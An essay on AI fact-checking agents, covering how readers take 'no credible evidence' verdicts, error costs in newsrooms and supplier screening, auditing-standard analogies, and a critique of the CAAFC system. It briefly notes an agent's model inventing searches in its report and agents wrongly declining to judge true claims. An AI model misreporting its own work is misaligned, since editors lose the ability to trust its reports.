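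In a September 2026 survey, Wack and Warren asked 1,000 US adults how often they thought Grok answers "true" when someone asks it to check a claim. The median answer was in the 45–54% range, which matches Grok's record if we count only its "true" and "false" verdicts. People therefore don't seem to assume that Grok mostly debunks claims, but Wack and Warren didn't ask whether respondents believe Grok.

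People's stated trust in AI fact checks might not predict how they react to one. Glauser describes experiments by Cameron Martel and a colleague with more than 14,000 participants, in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28%. Among people who had little trust in fact-checkers, the labels still reduced sharing of false headlines by more than 16%. Similarly, someone who says chatbots are unreliable may still reject a story because a chatbot called it unsupported.

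Trust can also change while someone uses a tool. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked the statistical claims in an article with a browser extension that combined AI verdicts with charts of the underlying data. Their trust in the AI grew when several tools agreed and fell when the AI's outputs were inconsistent. That is a sensible way to judge an AI, but a reader who sees only "no credible evidence" under a post has nothing to compare the verdict with.

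### Three ways to report an empty search

After the same failed search for the *Maren*'s inspection, an agent might write "I found nothing", "unverifiable" or "no credible evidence". No published experiment seems to compare how readers react to these three wordings.

The closest study is *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2021), which examined whether people take the verdicts "Mixed Evidence", "Divided Evidence" and "Lack of Evidence" as neutral. It found that people can read "Lack of Evidence" to mean the claim is false. The study predates ChatGPT, so its participants had no experience of chatbots failing to find information.

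Readers may have learnt this interpretation from fact-checkers. Schlichtkrull and colleagues note in their instructions to annotators that many fact-checking organisations label a claim "refuted", or similar, when no evidence supports it, even if they have no evidence against it. Someone used to such verdicts could reasonably read an AI's "no credible evidence" as a polite "false".

A longer explanation may not prevent the misunderstanding. Fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) knew that readers sometimes remember only "true" or "false", however carefully the article explains the verdict. One, a journalist in Poland, would rather have readers remember a short sentence, such as one saying that the claim goes against the most recent reports. An agent could similarly write "six searches found no record of this inspection", which is nearly as short as a label and much harder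 to mistake for a denial.

An experiment could test whether that works. Researchers would choose perhaps 40 obscure claims, half of them true, for which an agent had searched and found nothing. They would randomly assign each participant to one of the three wordings or to a control group with no fact check, and keep the rest of the text identical. Participants would then estimate the probability that each claim is true. They would also say whether the agent had found a source that contradicts it, which would show who had mistaken a lack of sources for a refutation.

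The researchers would also need to know how much readers should change their estimates, which depends on search recall, the share of existing records that the agent finds. They could tell half of each group that recall is 30% and the other half that it is 95%. By Bayes' rule, a reader who starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely to be true should go down to about 41% in the first case and 5% in the second. If readers of "no credible evidence" went down to 20% in both cases, the phrase would be overriding the information about the search. If readers take "unverifiable" literally, their estimate should stay at 50%, because a search that could not have succeeded is no evidence against the claim.

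Such a test is practical. If estimates vary between people with a standard deviation of 30 points, about 560 participants per wording would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, even if each person judged only one claim. Using 40 claims would avoid a weakness of the result for ChatGPT's uncertainty, which relies on two headlines. The researchers could also attribute the fact check to either an AI or a human, to test whether readers conclude more when a chatbot searches and finds nothing than when a person does.

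## Using AI fact checks in newsrooms and due diligence

Editors and analysts have to use a fact check's verdict to decide whether to run a story or sign a contract. A mistaken verdict can harm their own or other people's finances, reputation or safety.

### What each error costs

Suppose an engineer tells a reporter that the *Maren* has failed an inspection, but an agent misses the inspector's report and writes "no credible evidence". The newspaper may drop a true story, and passengers won't learn about the corroded plates. The reporter may also stop trusting an honest source. If the newspaper prints the agent's wording, it publicly suggests that the engineer lied. If the agent instead confirms a false tip, the newspaper harms an innocent company and may have to pay damages.

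In due diligence, an empty search can make a buyer too strict or too lenient, depending on the claim. If a supplier claims to hold a safety certificate and the agent can't find it, the buyer may reject a sound company. If the buyer asks whether a regulator has ever fined the supplier and the agent finds nothing, the buyer may clear a bad one. A rule that treats every claim as false until the agent finds support for it could lead to both errors, because the buyer would assume that the supplier has no certificate and has never been fined.

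An editor can turn these costs into a threshold. If *F* is the cost of printing a false story and *D* the cost of dropping a true one, printing has the lower expected cost when the probability *p* that the story is true satisfies

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*)

An editor who considers a false accusation nine times as bad as a lost story should therefore be at least 90% sure before printing. A buyer who would lose 20 times as much from accepting a bad supplier as from turning away a sound one should refuse any supplier with more than a 1/21 (about 5%) chance of a serious problem. Both calculations leave out the option of getting more evidence, which may take only a phone call to the port.

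People who run these checks usually notice when an agent confirms something false, because a newspaper that prints a falsehood gets complaints and a bad supplier eventually fails to deliver. They rarely find out that the agent was wrong to hold back a true story or reject a sound supplier. Staff who adjust the agent in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too reluctant to confirm true stories and sound suppliers.

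### A screening that is 99% right

A high success rate can also hide the more serious error. Suppose a buyer has an agent screen 1,000 suppliers for adverse events such as fines, fraud cases or detained ships, and 30 of the suppliers have had one. The agent's search recall is 70%, and it never raises a false alarm.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 30 suppliers with an adverse event | 21 | 9 |
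| 970 suppliers without one | 0 | 970 |

Of the 979 suppliers that the agent clears, 970 have no adverse event, so over 99% of its clearances are right, but it still misses 30% of the events. The 99% is high mostly because bad suppliers are rare. An agent that cleared everyone without searching would be right 97% of the time.

The search lowers a cleared supplier's chance of having an adverse event from 3% to 0.9%, well below the buyer's limit of 5%. But if a former employee has warned the buyer about one supplier, the buyer might put that supplier's chance at 20% before the search. An empty search lowers it only to 7%, still above the limit, so the buyer should refuse this supplier or investigate further, even though the agent's report looks the same as the other 978.

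Real agents also raise false alarms, for example by confusing two companies with similar names. If an agent wrongly flagged 2% of the sound suppliers, it would add about 19 false alarms to the 21 real cases. Nearly half of the flagged suppliers would then be sound, so someone has to open each record before the buyer rejects anyone. A false document can also mislead an agent, as it did in the supplier task in *DRNoise*.

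Whether to recheck the cleared suppliers depends on how much a missed problem would cost the buyer. If a manual check costs €200 and would find 80% of the events that the agent missed, checking all 979 suppliers would cost €195,800 and find about seven more bad ones. That is worthwhile if each would otherwise cost the buyer more than about €27,000. The buyer could also recheck only the suppliers with the largest contracts. Either way, the person rechecking has to search sources the agent didn't, such as a court registry.

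### What auditors do when nobody answers

Auditors of company accounts often have to deal with people not replying. To check that a customer owes a company money, for example, an auditor may write to the customer and ask. The International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) call this an external confirmation, and ISA 505 contains the rules. The Australian version, AUASB's *ASA 505 External Confirmations* (2019), conforms to ISA 505 and counts both unanswered and undelivered letters as non-responses.

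After each non-response, the auditor must perform "alternative audit procedures". If a customer doesn't reply, the auditor can look for a later payment from that customer or for shipping documents. The auditor assumes neither that the debt is real nor that it is invented. If only a reply would be good enough evidence and none arrives, the auditor must consider how this affects the published audit opinion. A fact-checking agent that stops after an empty search has skipped the equivalent step of looking for other evidence.

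ISA 505 has a separate rule for requests that ask the recipient to reply only if they disagree. Silence then counts as agreement, although the recipient may never have opened the letter. Auditors may rely on these "negative confirmations" alone only under four conditions:

- The risk of a serious misstatement is low, and the auditor has evidence that the company's own controls work.
- The items are numerous, small and similar.
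- The auditor expects very few discrepancies.
- The auditor knows of no reason why recipients would ignore the request.

Clearing suppliers because a search found nothing resembles a negative confirmation, in which an auditor treats the lack of a reply as agreement. This may be acceptable for hundreds of small stationery suppliers, but not for the company that will operate a ferry route, or whenever the agent can't read the relevant records. The FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023) prohibits negative confirmations altogether.

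It also warns auditors that a software connection to a bank or other third party may confirm that the listed figures are accurate without showing that the list is complete. An agent connected to a database of fines has the same problem, because it can confirm the fines it finds but can't assume that the database covers every regulator.

Other practices in ISA 505 would also suit a reporter. An auditor can leave the amount blank and ask the recipient to fill it in, because a recipient who is shown a figure may agree to it without checking, though this may bring fewer replies. A reporter who phones the port could likewise ask "What was the result on 14 May?" instead of "Did the *Maren* fail?" *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, a guide from the accountancy body ICAEW, advises writing to a named person who knows about the matter, which makes a useful reply more likely.

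The Australian version of ISA 500, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* (2022), requires an auditor who gets inconsistent evidence from two sources to decide what further work would resolve the inconsistency and consider whether it affects the rest of the audit. ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, guidance from the Kenyan accountancy body, adds that the reliability of each source remains in doubt until that work is done. Cost and difficulty alone don't excuse an auditor from a necessary procedure. So if Calder Line's staff numbers conflict, an analyst should not just choose the newer one. If the company turns out to have overstated its staff, the analyst should also recheck its other figures.

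The rules are changing slowly. AUASB (2025) issued amendments to both Australian standards in October 2025. In August 2026, the international standard-setter, IAASB (2026), proposed revising ISA 500 and two related standards. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, rather than just consider them. They would not be allowed to design their work to favour evidence that supports the company's claims or to exclude evidence that contradicts them. IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in Going Concern & Fraud* (2025) describes a similar duty to consider contradictory evidence when judging whether a company can stay in business.

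The proposals treat information as audit evidence only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it. By that standard, an AI-written summary of a supplier isn't evidence until someone has checked its sources. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for the final text. The new rules would take effect about 18 months after approval, around mid-2029. The target for a revised ISA 505 is early 2028.

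These standards don't bind reporters or analysts. Auditors also have an advantage over reporters, because the company under audit can authorise its bank to answer them. But the standards show that a profession can require further work when a source doesn't reply or sources disagree, without requiring certainty.

### What a usable report contains

An editor can decide what further work to do only if the agent reports what it did. For the ferry claim, a sound report might look like this:

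| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as checked | Calder Line's ship *Maren* failed a hull inspection in May 2025 |
| Time of search | 3 June 2025, 10:20 to 10:26 |
| Queries | Six, all in English and listed in full; four name the company, two name the ship |
| Pages opened | Company press release, 20 May 2025; port authority's general page on inspections, undated |
| Found but not readable | Regional newspaper article, 16 May 2025, behind a paywall; headline "Ferry held in port" |
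| Records not searched | The port's inspection register, because it consists of scanned documents |
| What the pages establish | The company states that its ships hold valid certificates; neither page gives the result of the inspection |
| Finding | Not found. The register may contain the result, so the claim is not unverifiable |
| Next step | Read the register for May under *Maren*, or phone the port authority |

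The program should copy the queries, times and page addresses from its log. If the language model generates them instead, it may list a search that never took place. The report should also distinguish pages the agent opened from pages that only appeared in search results.

A list of links doesn't show that the sources are reliable. In Full Fact's trial, one chatbot supported a claim involving Sir Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, with links to the kind of fake news article that Full Fact often debunks. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) summarises what professional fact-checkers require, drawing on the interviews in *Show Me the Work*. Fact-checkers look for primary sources, such as the bill in the tax fact check, explain why they chose a source, and record the date of each piece of evidence.

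Each source may need up to three dates: when the event happened, when the page was first published, and when it was last updated. A page updated yesterday may contain a staff count from 2023. If the agent finds only one of these dates, it should label which one it is.

"Not found" and "unverifiable" should have separate fields. A search log is enough to support "not found", but the program should accept "unverifiable" only if the agent states who holds the decisive record, why outsiders can't see it, and which other records or witnesses it considered. This also keeps the agent from assuming that a claim can't be checked because the evidence isn't online. For example, the port inspector may be willing to describe the inspection by phone, and a crew member may have photographs.

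The program can restrict the outdated-data explanation in the same way. Before labelling a figure outdated, the agent should have to give the date each figure applies to and cite a later record that shows the change. In the staff-count example, a payroll return from September 2026 listing 480 employees would qualify, but the company's own statement wouldn't, because it is one of the two sources in dispute. Without such a record, the agent can report both figures with their dates and mark the reason for the difference as unknown.

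### Testing with claims known to be true

Even a well-designed report doesn't show how often the agent wrongly calls true claims unverifiable. A newsroom can measure this by mixing claims it knows to be true into the agent's ordinary work.

Suppose a newsroom tests an AI agent on 200 true claims, each settled by a public source the agent can open, and the agent returns 38 of them as unverifiable. The estimated error rate is 19%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty from a sample, gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 25%. The newsroom can therefore rule out an error rate of 5%, but it can't tell whether the rate is 16% or 23%.

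A newsroom should test the agent on claims like the ones it actually checks. They should not all come from published fact checks, which the agent could look up. A local newspaper could use court results, council votes and inspections that its reporters have confirmed from documents but not yet written about. Some of the claims should be more recent than the model's knowledge cutoff.

The average error rate may hide a large difference between kinds of claims. If 100 of the 200 claims concern national events and 100 concern local ones, the agent might make 8 of its 38 errors on the national claims and 30 on the local ones. The error rates would then be 8% for national claims (with an interval of 4% to 15%) and 30% for local ones (22% to 40%). In that case, an editor could reasonably use the agent to check claims about national politics but not claims about harbour inspections.

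To find out what to fix, the newsroom can give the agent the page that settles each of the 38 claims and ask it to check them again. If it then gets 30 right, better access to local records may help. If it still declines to judge most of them, the instructions or the model need to change.

The test also needs false claims and claims that public sources can't settle, or an agent could get a perfect score by confirming everything. Results on these claims also help an editor interpret an "unverifiable" verdict. Suppose 600 of 1,000 incoming reports are true, and the agent wrongly returns 19% of them as unverifiable, along with 40% of the 400 false ones. The verdict then covers 114 true reports and 160 false ones, so about 42% of them are true. An editor who discarded them all would lose 114 true reports.

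A buyer can estimate the agent's search recall by including companies with known adverse events. If the agent finds 70 of 100 such events, its recall is probably between 60% and 78%, so it would miss an average of 7 to 12 of the 30 events in the screening example. It may miss more, because known events are probably easier to find than undiscovered ones.

### Tools that date evidence and look for originals

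Some researchers have tried to build good reporting practice into the agent. CAAFC (Chronological Actionable Automated Fact-Checker) first splits a claim into simple parts. It asks a language model which primary sources could settle them, and tells it to avoid news articles and encyclopedias. It then uses Google's AI Mode, which searches the web and summarises the results, to find information with dates, starting with those sources. The search covers both the time of the claim and the present. A model judges each part of the claim, and CAAFC writes an explanation that corrects any errors and cites the evidence.

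Eldifrawi and colleagues tested CAAFC with a version of Google's open model Gemma 3 that needs only 17 gigabytes of graphics memory. They first used the evidence supplied with three benchmarks, then removed claims whose labels they considered unreliable, and finally had CAAFC collect its own evidence, with dates.

| Benchmark | Supplied evidence, all claims | Supplied evidence, disputed claims removed | Dated evidence, disputed claims removed |
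|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (500 claims) | 78.0% | 88% | 89.4% |
| CoverBench (733) | 72.9% | 81% | 82.9% |
| FACTors (5,000) | 87.0% | 91.4% | 91.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from removing claims. CAAFC was initially right on 390 of the 500 AVeriTeC claims. The researchers then removed 57, and 390 correct answers out of the remaining 443 is 88%. The same calculation gives the increases on the other two benchmarks, where they removed 73 and 245 claims. It looks as if CAAFC had been wrong on every removed claim and did no better on the rest. Its own dated evidence then added 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points.

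The removals could still be justified if the benchmark's labels were wrong. The researchers removed a claim when three language models, given Google's evidence, all contradicted the benchmark with the same verdict. They attribute these conflicts to old evidence or missing context in the benchmark. Three people reviewed 100 of the 375 removed claims and largely agreed that Google's evidence was better.

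One published example suggests the opposite. AVeriTeC labels as true a claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" masks don't stop the public from catching the coronavirus. Google's evidence came from a 2021 newspaper timeline, which reported that the Surgeon General had discouraged the public from wearing masks in early 2020, that officials had wanted to save masks for health workers, and that they later reversed this guidance. All three models called the claim false, and the researchers treat the benchmark's evidence as outdated.

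But the claim is about what the Surgeon General said before the reversal, so nothing in the newer passage contradicts it. The best source would be the original 2020 statement, not a timeline written a year later. Here a system designed to handle dates well seems to have made the outdated-data mistake, and the cleaning step removed the claim instead of counting the error.

When Eldifrawi and colleagues removed the search for primary sources, accuracy did not change significantly. They keep the step because it should make the evidence less biased and easier to reproduce. That is reasonable, since a score based on labels doesn't measure whether a reader could trace the claim to its origin.

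The tool may also choose the wrong primary source. Eldifrawi and colleagues discuss President Trump's 2025 claim that the Biden administration had spent millions on making mice transgender. They count spending records on the White House website as a primary source and say that people read them as supporting the claim, which news outlets had called false. Trump's own administration ran that website in 2025, so it was not an independent source. Auditors generally consider evidence from outside a company more reliable than the company's own, and a fact checker should treat a claimant's own publications with the same caution. The original grant documents would be better evidence of what the money paid for.

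The benchmark scores reveal little about the errors that matter here. The researchers counted "misleading" and "partially true" claims as false, so almost 93% of the FACTors claims were labeled false. A program that always answered "false" would have scored higher on the full set than CAAFC's 87%. On AVeriTeC, they merged missing and conflicting evidence into a single "unverifiable" label, so the scores don't show whether a search found no evidence or found sources that disagreed.

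CAAFC's way of combining verdicts could also produce false "unverifiable" verdicts. It marks the whole claim false if any part is false, and otherwise unverifiable if any part is unverifiable. If each part of a true claim has an independent 10% chance of being wrongly marked unverifiable, and no part is marked false, a four-part claim has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of being marked unverifiable. Showing the verdict on each part would make these errors less harmful, because an editor could see, for example, that only the date was unverified.

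The models also differed in how much evidence they needed to call a claim true. One claim was that Canadian living standards fell in 2023 and that people were worse off at the end of the last government than at its beginning. The evidence was that output per person fell for six quarters in a row, from mid-2022 to the end of 2023. gpt-oss-120b answered "unverifiable" and Gemma answered "true". The label was "true", so the scoring counted gpt-oss-120b's more cautious answer as a mistake. But Gemma's answer goes further than the evidence, because six quarters don't cover a government's whole term.

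CAAFC takes about six seconds per claim without the explanation steps, so it is practical for checking large numbers of claims. But the researchers tested it only in English, and they warn that Google's ranking may favour some political viewpoints. The model that gives the verdict reads another model's summary, so a person still has to open the original source. Because the system sends each claim to Google, an analyst working on a confidential deal may not be able to use it.

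### When a first pass saves work

The main reason to use AI for a first pass is speed. A researcher quoted by Columbia Journalism Review points out that a correction on social media does more good the earlier it appears. No newsroom has enough staff to check every doubtful post. An AI agent can also find documents that a hurried reporter would miss.

The information-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield describes a case where this worked. He suspected that Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, had invented a quotation. His own fact-checking prompt, Deep Background, concluded that it hadn't and gave links, which he followed to check. The prompt is 3,500 words long and took him months to perfect, and a full run needs a paid account and many searches. A reporter who types one question into a free chatbot shouldn't expect the same quality.

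How much time the first pass saves depends on the rechecking. Suppose a full manual check takes *m* minutes, and reading the agent's report and opening its sources takes *a* minutes. If those sources settle a share *s* of the claims, and the rest still need a full check, the average time per claim is

*a* + (1 − *s*)*m*

Using the agent saves time on average only if the share of claims it settles is greater than the time spent on its report divided by the time a manual check takes. If the report takes 10 minutes and a manual check takes 40, the agent has to settle more than a quarter of the claims. If it settles 60% and the rest still need a manual check, the average time per claim falls from 40 minutes to 26.

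A busy newsroom could cut the average from 26 minutes to 10 by skipping the claims that the agent left open, but at the error rate in the example above, it would lose 19 of every 100 true stories that a public source could settle. Rechecking is quick when the agent has found something, because a reporter can open the inspector's report and read the result. If the agent found nothing, the reporter has to search again.

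Asking another chatbot is quicker than that search but can't replace it. After Full Fact published its article on AI-generated pictures of the Earth, Grok and one Gemini model used it to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong. A reporter who asked two chatbots might have got the same wrong answer from both, or conflicting answers that could only be resolved by checking the original source.

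If an organisation publishes its AI agent's objections without checking them, Calder Line, the engineer or the newspaper's reporter would have to prove that a true statement is true. A program can produce such objections much faster than anyone can answer them. The organisation should therefore check every accusation before publishing it, and budget for the time this takes.

A newsroom could reasonably have an agent collect documents for every claim and a reporter open any page that seems to settle one. Someone who can phone the port could then check the important claims that remain. A buyer could accept searches that find nothing for small, easily replaced suppliers and order a manual check of the large ones. In both cases, the test with known claims would show whether the agent finds enough to be worth its cost.
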